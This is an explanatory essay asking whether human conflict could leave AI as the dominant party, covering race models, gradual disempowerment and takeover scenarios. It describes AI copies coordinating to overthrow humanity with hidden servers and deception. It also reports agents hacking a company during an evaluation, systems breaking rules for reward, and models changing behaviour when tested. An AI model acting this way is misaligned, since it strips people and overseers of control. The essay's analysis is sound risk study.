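# Whether AI could become the dominant party if human conflict and division leave it unconstrained

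## The argument, its premises and where it comes from

Writers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) usually fear either that people might use it to harm other people or that people might lose control of AI systems whose aims differ from their own. A smaller group connects the two dangers. They argue that people who compete, quarrel or fight with each other will fail to limit AI, and that AI systems, rather than any human side, will become the dominant party, meaning the one whose choices decide what happens when its aims conflict with those of others.

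The argument is speculative. No AI system has ever held such a position, so nobody can check the whole of it against experience. Its parts are easier to check, and most of them are claims about people rather than about machines. It has four premises:

1. Rivals who compete or fight build more capable AI, and give it more authority under fewer limits, than they would choose if they could act together.
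2. Politically divided societies fail to set limits on AI, or fail to keep them.
3. AI systems, not one of the human sides, gain the resulting power.
4. People do not unite in time to take that power back.

If all four hold, AI becomes the dominant party.

Premise 1 compares what rivals do with what they would do if they could decide jointly. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart give an everyday example in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. A company could switch to a less dangerous pesticide, but the safer product costs more, so buyers may go to a competitor that still uses the cheaper one. If they do, the company loses business and the more dangerous pesticide is still used on the fields. Premise 1 describes the same situation, with safety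 testing or human sign-off in place of the safer pesticide.

Premise 3 separates the argument from an ordinary warning about arms races, which normally leave one state stronger than another. If premise 3 is false, division and weak limits could still lead to a terrible war or an AI-equipped dictatorship, but some group of people would be in charge. The argument needs premise 4 because people can sometimes take back power they have handed over.

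### What the premises assume about AI

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. By late 2026 such agents have a crucial role in engineering new AI systems, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Agents also do things that nobody asked them to do. In July 2026, during an evaluation by the developer OpenAI, agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper cites investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

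In reinforcement learning, a central method of training, "reward" is a score that developers assign to a system's behaviour. They adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a capable system may find a way to score highly that they never intended. A less visible problem is that the score depends on what the system does, not why. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour when the system is used in new situations. A system whose aims differ from those its developers or users intended is called misaligned. Testing is a less reliable check for misalignment because the most advanced systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

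Misalignment in this sense requires neither malice nor consciousness. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric project.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger outright, but it gives no reason to think the danger likely. The argument does not strictly need superintelligence. AI would probably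 need it to seize power against human resistance, but might not need it for a slow transfer of power that people go along with.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably predict, limit or override what AI systems do. It is a weaker condition than AI dominance. A company can lose control of an agent for a weekend, then discover what happened and switch it off, without the agent ever having decided anything important. Misalignment alone is not loss of control either, because people can contain a misaligned system that has little access to anything. Several of the works below establish something about misalignment or loss of control but fall well short of establishing dominance.

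### Who has made the argument

The best-known version comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Nexus* (2024) describes two ways AI could lead to disaster. AI could inflame existing human conflicts, with a "Silicon Curtain" dividing rival powers as the Iron Curtain did in the Cold War. Or the curtain could divide all humans from AI, with algorithms running people's lives in ways nobody can understand or stop. Harari thinks it is a mistake to single out China, Russia or a post-democratic United States as the source of the danger, because people in all three countries share the second threat.

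Harari presents these two scenarios side by side in the prologue to *Nexus*, without making one a cause of the other. He connects them in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, where he calls loss of control the main risk and says that humanity has the wisdom to handle AI only if it cooperates. He writes that dictators and populist leaders see the world as a jungle in which the strong prey on the weak, but overlook AI as a new predator. If humans fight among themselves, he argues, all of them will be "easy prey to AI".

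That sentence summarizes the whole argument, and it is also the least supported part of Harari's version. He supports premise 3 by arguing that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can make decisions by itself, whereas knives and bombs do not decide whom to kill. This shows that AI could in principle be a party to a conflict, but not how it would prevail over the armed and well-funded humans who are also parties to it.

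Rendall and colleagues explain in more detail how this could happen. They see three dangers in a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. A country might lose the race, or the race might start a war, and both dangers are familiar to students of arms races. The third, unfamiliar danger is that humans lose control of what they have built. Scholars of international relations call the world of states an anarchy because no authority stands above the states. A state with a decisive lead in AI could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. But Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

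They support premise 1 by arguing that racing reduces caution, leaving less time and money for work on alignment and increasing secrecy. They support premise 3 with an older idea, that power, resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to acquire them. They add that states will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so the most powerful systems will probably come from governments trying to extend their influence. They don't consider any of this inevitable, and they doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence at all. Their version of premise 1 is therefore partly a warning that American talk of a race could bring about a contest between states.

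In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. They examine three hypotheses: that such conflicts make war between great powers more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI. They find reasonable support for the first two. They call the third the most speculative and a priority for further work.

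They think the link might exist because combatants could deploy AI in haste, give it riskier affordances (the access, permissions and powers to act that people give an AI system), and find its failures harder to notice and correct. All of this depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining AI capable enough to be dangerous, and Kempkey and colleagues do not try to forecast when that might happen. They see little direct evidence on how conflict affects loss of control. Even if they are right, their reasoning supports only premise 1 and perhaps the beginning of premise 3. They do not address whether AI would keep the power it gained.

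### Division as one cause among several

A cause is necessary if the effect never happens without it, and sufficient if the effect always follows from it. A contributing cause is neither, but it makes the effect more likely, other things being equal, as smoking does with lung cancer. Supporters of the argument need only claim that division is a contributing cause.

Some researchers argue that human unity would not make superintelligence safe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if "any company or group" (as quoted by Lawfare) builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. This would apply even to a united and well-meaning group. Some people propose banning private development and handing the work to one international institute. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why not use international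 cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, that nobody has the technical ability to do it safely. They compare the institute to an international collaboration of alchemists, which could not turn lead into gold any more than a single alchemist could. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, likewise argues that even a single project under tight international controls would by far most likely end with everyone dead (MIRI, 2025).

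If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, disaster does not require human division, which would have almost no effect on what happens once someone builds superintelligence. Division would still greatly affect whether anyone builds it, because a ban has to hold everywhere and states that cannot act together will struggle to impose one.

At the other extreme, someone who thinks alignment is easy should also expect division to make little difference, because even careless rivals would then build AI that does what they intend. The argument is strongest for people between these extremes, who think that safe development is possible but takes time and restraint, both of which rivalry reduces. How much division adds to the danger therefore depends on how difficult alignment is, a technical question that evidence about human conflict cannot resolve.

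Division is not sufficient either. People have fought one another throughout history, and so far no machine has gained power as a result. Writing for AI Impacts, Grace and her co-authors raise two objections to the related claim that AI will worsen arms races and similar traps until they threaten humanity. They know of no case in which such a trap has led to an outcome that bad. They also argue that AI could improve matters, for instance by giving rivals better information about who is ahead, since racing makes most sense when the result is in doubt. Rendall and colleagues also say that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements. Neither objection refutes premise 1, but together they mean that a supporter has to show that AI's harmful effects outweigh its helpful ones.

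### How the premises combine

The conclusion by this route needs all four premises, so its probability is the product of four numbers:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(2 | 1) is the probability that premise 2 is true if premise 1 is true. Kempkey and colleagues use a product of this kind for the risk that a small war grows into a great-power war. They multiply the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting then escalates, and the chance that nobody defuses it. They decline to do the same for loss of control because, they say, any figures would give false precision.

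Suppose the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, numbers invented only to show the arithmetic. Their product is about 4%. A person who agrees with everything except premise 3 gets 19% if they put that premise at 0.9, and 0.4% if they put it at 0.02. Long chains are also less secure than they seem. Four steps that each have an 80% chance of being true have only a 41% chance of all being true. However, the product covers only the route through human division, so the chance that a united but careless humanity loses control has to be added.

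Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results is correct only if the premises are independent, and these are not. Hostility between great powers, for example, could make rivals less cautious, domestic limits harder to pass and a joint response less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hostile world and a calm world are equally likely, and that the premises are independent within each.

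| | Hostile world | Calm world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1: rivals loosen limits | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Premise 2: divided societies fail to limit AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Premise 3: AI gains the power | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Premise 4: people do not unite in time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.052 |

Multiplying the four averages gives 0.025. The true figure is 0.052, about twice as high, because the premises tend to come true in the same world. The formula with the vertical bars accounts for this. If premise 1 is true, the world is probably the hostile one, so the probability of premise 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

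Dependence between premises can also lower the overall probability. If AI systems visibly gained power at everyone's expense, people might put their quarrels aside, so premise 3 coming true would make premise 4 less likely. When several routes lead to the same disaster, it is easy to count the same danger twice if they share a cause. Two routes with a 5% chance each have a combined chance below 10% if they open in the same circumstances. Kempkey and colleagues warn of this double counting in their own work, where the spread of AI capabilities drives several pathways at once.

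They add another caution about their estimates that also applies here. When they call an increase in some risk "likely", they mean they are confident that the risk goes up, not that it goes up by much. Somebody could be nearly certain that human division makes AI dominance more probable and still think AI dominance is very improbable.

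## What it would mean for AI to be the dominant party

Premise 3 of the argument is that AI systems, rather than one of the human sides, end up with the power. AI would have that power, and so be the dominant party over humanity as a whole, if two conditions held. First, whenever AI systems and people chose differently on questions big enough to shape the course of civilisation, the AI systems' choices would decide what happened. Second, no group of people could change this, even by acting together.

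Both conditions concern what would happen in a conflict, so AI could be dominant without any conflict. A landlord who can evict a tenant at will has power over the tenant even while the two get on well.

The definition requires AI systems to have aims, but not feelings. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the preferences of AI systems as a summary of what they reliably do, and makes no claim about their inner states. In this sense, AI systems that manage investments aim for more data centres if they reliably steer money towards building them. Speaking of AI as a single party also assumes that the systems work towards roughly the same outcomes, which is far from certain.

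### Three ways to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a 2024 paper for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it, a question that writers on AI takeover have mostly neglected. People might not, because "power" has two meanings. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and her patients gain years of health, so both have more of it. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money and other resources help with almost any goal. That reason concerns power-to, and by itself it does not show that AI would rule anyone.

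Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment that could still follow. One is domination, which is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but doesn't dominate them, because the coach acts with their consent and for their good. An AI system that ran a country's electricity grid would dominate that country if it threatened a blackout to make the government withdraw a shutdown order.

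Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a decent life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. This can happen without anyone ordering it. If AI-run firms outbid farmers and households for land and energy, people could go hungry even while the economy booms.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. For example, AI systems might decide what to do with most of the planet's land and energy. People would live comfortably on the rest and take no orders, but they would have no say in civilisation's future.

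AI dominance is closest to disenfranchisement. AI could dominate one town, or incapacitate the people of one region, without determining what happens to humanity as a whole. Bales thinks that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. Whether a system would gain from controlling civilisation depends largely on how far its goals extend. A trading system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute would gain nothing, while a system that pursues as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, might gain a great deal.

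Rendall and colleagues raise the idea of AI as a "hierarch" above states. Today a government that loses a dispute can arm itself, look for allies or fight. Under AI dominance, the United States and China might both keep their governments and armies, but neither could start or stop a war if the AI chose otherwise. If one of the two countries ruled the other, that would also be a hierarchy, but people would still be in charge.

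### The sudden route

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to take over the world. Everyone else combined could not resist the party that held it. AI might gain such a lead if AI systems became good enough at AI research that each generation built a better one faster than people could follow. A system far ahead of everyone might then break into other computers, manipulate officials or invent weapons.

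Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to dominance. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find and destroy a state's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon replies that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics expect espionage to erase any lead before long. Espionage is a better answer to a hostile state than to a hostile AI, because a misaligned AI system is still misaligned after another state steals it.

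Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that AI could become dominant through numbers, without being cleverer than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using another researcher's estimates, he calculated that the computers needed to train the first system with roughly human abilities could afterwards run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies. They would have no bodies, but they could use payment or deception to get people to act for them, operate machines remotely, and acquire servers that the authorities did not know about.

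Karnofsky assumes that the AI copies coordinate and try to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. Their numbers alone would not make them a military force, and until they secured property of their own, people could cut the power to the buildings that housed them. He thinks a large enough population would probably find a way around this. His argument shows that a takeover would not require superintelligence if the systems coordinated.

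Bales doubts that AI would find force worthwhile. People would retaliate, using whatever AI they still controlled, and if several AI systems were competing for power, people could ally with some against others. An AI system that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it, as countries often trade with neighbours they could invade. Rule by force makes most sense for systems of intermediate strength, and Bales is unsure whether that middle range exists. Weaker systems could not seize power over people, and much stronger ones would have little reason to rule, because they would need no human workers and human anger would pose little threat to them. Very strong systems might still take land and energy that people need without governing people.

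### The slow route

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. They say economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A bigger reason, in their view, is that these institutions cannot run without human work and thought, a need that AI could remove. Even brutal regimes have needed people, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to keep them alive.

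About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. People can buy what they want mainly because somebody pays them to work. They could slowly lose that buying power as AI does some of their work more cheaply. Firms that insist on human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that do not. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train and must be paid at least the minimum wage, with payroll taxes on top. Young people would stop preparing for jobs they expect to disappear, giving employers even more reason to automate. Wages might rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages along the way would not be strong evidence that they would last. As wages fell, so would people's share of spending, and firms would sell more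 to whoever still had money, increasingly other AI-run firms.

Culture changes in a similar way. Ideas spread from person to person, so an ideology that destroyed its believers has tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

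States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and tax revenue from AI could have the same effect. Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated security force might not, and it might detect a protest before it began. Elections could continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Competition between states encourages governments to replace people with AI in these roles, because they fear falling behind states that do.

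One institution may fail to correct the problems AI causes in another. If wages vanished, for instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend entirely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can also spend money on lobbying and advertising, which makes regulation less likely.

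AI could become the dominant party without any system seeking power. A manager automates a department to cut costs, a minister automates an agency to shorten queues, and a lonely person prefers an AI companion. Every system involved could be doing exactly what its user asked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which people gradually lose control through small decisions that each save time or money, until switching the systems off would take away people's livelihoods. Shutdown would still be technically possible at that point, but too harmful for anyone to choose.

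The process could stop at relative disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues' term for a situation in which people are richer than today but direct a shrinking part of what happens. They compare this to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever within states they do not run. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, energy and land. Either could amount to AI dominance if people could no longer reverse it.

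### Objections to the slow route

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and sometimes fight, and Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. His objection does more to weaken the claim that the slide is likely than the claim that it is possible. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but expect that an automated security force could suppress it. If they are right, resistance has to come while governments still need the people who are resisting.

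Another objection is that power would go to a few people, not to AI. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter considered concentrated power more likely than the disempowerment of everyone, given a few assumptions about the world, such as the absence of a global war. A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment seemed possible even if none of these assumptions fully broke down, and that the slow process matters partly because it makes a sudden takeover more likely. The commenter then asked how the shareholders of AI-run companies would lose out, since a well-run company makes its owners rich and rich people can have the economy produce what they want. The commenter asked for one plausible story in which AI ends up in power instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. *Gradual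 Disempowerment* describes general pressures but doesn't give such a story, which is the biggest gap in the case for the slow route.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds gradual disempowerment convincing only where the AI is misaligned or a few people monopolise power. He guesses that other versions are ten times less likely than a catastrophe from either of those causes. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might govern better. Even if it did, an AI system that settled everything and that nobody could overrule would still be the dominant party.

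*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says people will keep the political power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably will at first. But a vote changes something only if the officials, soldiers and machines responsible for carrying out the result do so, and on the slow route they might not.

People also disagree about whether humans could overcome their divisions if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI adviser. They might see the danger coming and agree to avoid it, but in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author doubted this. The co-author described neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make irreversible threats first, and the community with the weaker diplomat might reject a complicated deal for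 fear of a trap. The co-author was not certain, and said the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, which nobody has settled.

### Four hard cases

If a dictator ruled through AI systems that obeyed every order, this would be human rule through AI, not AI dominance, because the dictator's choices would prevail. Bales explicitly counts the whims of a single human as human influence over civilisation, so humanity as a whole is not disenfranchised even if almost every individual is. For the citizens, this may be no better than rule by AI. But it would make premise 3 false, and it would call for different remedies, since a dictator can change their mind or lose a power struggle. If the dictator died and the systems kept following the old orders, with no living person able to countermand them, the AI systems would be the dominant party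 because they would settle any new conflict.

A general who always follows the machine's advice but could refuse is harder to classify, because perfect agreement might mean that the machine is in control or only that its advice is good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, treats deference to AI as neither harmful in itself nor proof of disempowerment. Who is in charge depends on what would happen if the general refused. If the general's order would stand and the army would follow it, the general is in charge. If refusal would mean certain defeat, or if subordinates would act on the machine's plan anyway, the general has a formal right to refuse but no real power to do so. The general might also never think of refusing because the machine selects all the information on which the decision rests. Even then, one general's dependence would not make AI dominant over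 humanity. That would require similar dependence in enough places that nobody could reverse the outcome.

If AI runs the economy but humans own it, AI is not dominant as long as the owners can change the economy's direction. Most shareholders today have little idea of what their companies do from day to day, but they can replace the board. Ownership, however, is a legal claim that somebody has to enforce. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law which people and AI both accept would be enough, since people could live on the income from their property. Mohseni replies that once people have no means of pressure left, enforcement must come either from another AI, whose attitude to people then matters, or from a constraint built into the AI, which is a form of alignment. If nobody carried out the owners' instructions, the owners would be like the British monarch, in whose name officials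 collect taxes that the monarch cannot spend. AI would then be dominant, even if humans were still the legal owners. The comparison is also mildly reassuring, because English kings lost their power through open revolt, which was easy to notice.

Finally, a war might destroy so much that neither people nor AI systems control very much. Governments would have collapsed, and the surviving AI systems would keep a few factories and weapons running but be unable to impose anything on anyone. This would not be AI dominance, because humanity would have lost a great deal of control without AI gaining it.

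### Keeping what matters without controlling AI

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) generalize that last distinction in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, arguing that AI can cause people to lose control through disruption alone, without gaining control itself. They criticize most writing on the subject for never defining control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable, but not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. This definition does not mention power over AI. For example, someone who wants a secure food supply has control if they can choose that goal and get the food.

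They list four requirements for human control. People must be able to set and change goals. People also need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. And the parts of the system they rely on must have goals that fit with theirs. Control also comes in levels, so a hospital could lose track of how an AI system schedules operations and still reliably treat patients.

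People could, in principle, keep what they care about without being able to direct AI. Farmers do not control the weather, but with irrigation and grain stores they can still produce food. The comparison fails if AI competes with people for land and water, which the weather does not do. Comfort alone would not be enough, because people could be well cared for and still be unable to set many of their own goals, much as a well-kept dog has no say in how the household runs.

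Mohseni has a mathematical model of when people could do well alongside AI that does not care about them. They have two kinds of leverage, which are the AI's need for what they supply and the damage they could do to it if cooperation broke down. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people, and γ the output it would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce. Let x be the share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. An agreement that leaves them better off than that is possible only if

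x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people in Mohseni's model need only a quarter of them (x = 0.25). If the AI would keep 60% of its productivity without people, and a conflict would reduce its output by 10%, the right-hand side is 0.5 and a good agreement is possible. If it would keep 95% and a conflict would reduce its output by only 2%, the right-hand side is 0.07 and no good agreement is possible. If growth then raised the fourfold gain to twentyfold, people would need only 5% of the resources, and a good agreement would be possible again. But if the AI needs nothing from people and they cannot harm it, the right-hand side is zero, and no amount of growth makes a good agreement possible.

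Even when the condition holds, an AI system that bargains well might give people only the minimum it must. But Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted without touching what people have would leave them no worse off. He assumes but does not prove that more capable AI will need people less and be harder for them to hurt.

One of his results bears directly on human division. If several groups of people can each supply the same thing that AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would with no agreement at all, however badly the AI needs the supply. A coalition that jointly controlled the world's advanced chips would have leverage over AI, while rival chip-makers competing for AI's business would have almost none. Everyone outside the coalition would depend on how its members chose to use that leverage.

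## How competition weakens the limits placed on AI

Rivalry can also do harm before AI has any power, while people are still deciding how carefully to build it and how much to let it do. According to premise 1, rivals limit AI less than they would if they could decide together. Peacetime competition is the milder form of this pressure and the easier to study.

A state can end up in such a competition without wanting one. If a country enlarges its army because it fears invasion, its neighbour can't see the motive and enlarges its own army in response. Both have spent a great deal without becoming safer. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

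Rendall and colleagues think AI could produce an intense security dilemma, because some people believe that whoever builds superintelligence first could take over the world. A government that believes this sees a rival's laboratory as a threat, even if the rival only wants to avoid falling behind. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

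Companies face a similar problem, with customers and investors at stake instead of national survival. A company that expects a rival to launch next month may cut its own testing short. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts this pressure to deploy before adequate testing among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other danger from AI worse. A government can reduce the pressure within its borders by holding all companies to the same standard, but no authority can reliably do the same for states.

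Having many developers is dangerous even if all mean well. In a 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum counted 72 research projects in 37 countries on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The people behind several of these projects dismissed safety concerns. But even if ten careful developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them releases it. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

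### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

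The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

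The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Let L be the leader's advantage in capability and s its safety level. The trailing team can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just below s − L. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − L, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the trailing team values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

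s − L > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > L/e. If the leader's safety is above L/e, the rival gains by overtaking, and the leader has to cut its own safety to get back in front. The two teams go on undercutting each other until the leader's safety has fallen to L/e. The leader has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning and would only be adding risk. Its safety level is therefore L/e, or 1 if L/e is more than 1.

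| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At enmity 0.5, for example, the trailing team could overtake by dropping to a safety level of 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of success, worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the trailing team gains nothing by overtaking. The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows, so the increase in the chance of disaster from zero to 80% comes entirely from the teams' enmity.

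### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also examined what happens if teams know less about each other. They let chance set each team's capability at anywhere between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, because teams usually differ by more than any of them could make up by skipping precautions. If it is close to 0, the teams take no precautions at all. For an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

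| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

The teams are safer when they don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team without this information has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, and in most of those situations a small cut in safety would add risk without changing who wins. But a team that knows it is weak has reason to risk cutting safety, and so do two teams that know they are almost level.

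In the model, better information about who is ahead calms a race if it reveals a large lead, but makes a close race more dangerous. This complicates the hope Katja Grace and her co-authors raised that such information could calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for their AI models, so they know much more about each other than they did then.

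More information can sometimes reduce the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability, but 67% if each also knows the other's. Adding teams can occasionally help too. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Usually, though, more teams mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest reducing enmity through shared technology and joint projects, and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

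### What the model leaves out

The model's results follow from its assumptions, not from data on how developers behave, and its picture of a race is very simple. It assumes that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, whereas in reality some precautions make a product better. Teams choose their precautions once, cannot decline to build the AI, and face no regulator. The model also leaves out smaller accidents before the final disaster, which might lead teams to slow down.

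Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. Such attitudes are conceivable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

The model's largest omission for the argument about AI dominance is that "disaster" is undefined. A disaster could be an AI takeover, or an accident that kills many people and leaves the survivors in charge. The model supports premise 1 but has no bearing on premise 3, that AI systems gain the power.

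### Whether a lead buys time for safety

In the formula L/e, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, which seems to favor racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead of China, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. The leader could give up part of its lead to improve safety, for instance by doing extra alignment work when AI was improving fastest. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, and that having such a lead instead of one of a month or two would matter a great deal. The United States could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

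A country with a one-month lead can hardly stop for three months to repair a fault. Supporters of racing argue that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may need those systems' help to align more powerful ones.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from an assumption made by supporters of racing, that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other country, including those with nuclear weapons. If so, the other countries would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three circumstances in which an American project would not carry a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. China might not know how far the project had got, but huge data centres and their electricity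 use are hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. The United States therefore probably could not have both a comfortable lead and a rival that saw no need to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would catch up. But if AI improves that fast, methods for controlling one system may fail on the next, and researchers have very little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that people who expect a decisive advantage should also expect the danger of losing control to be greater.

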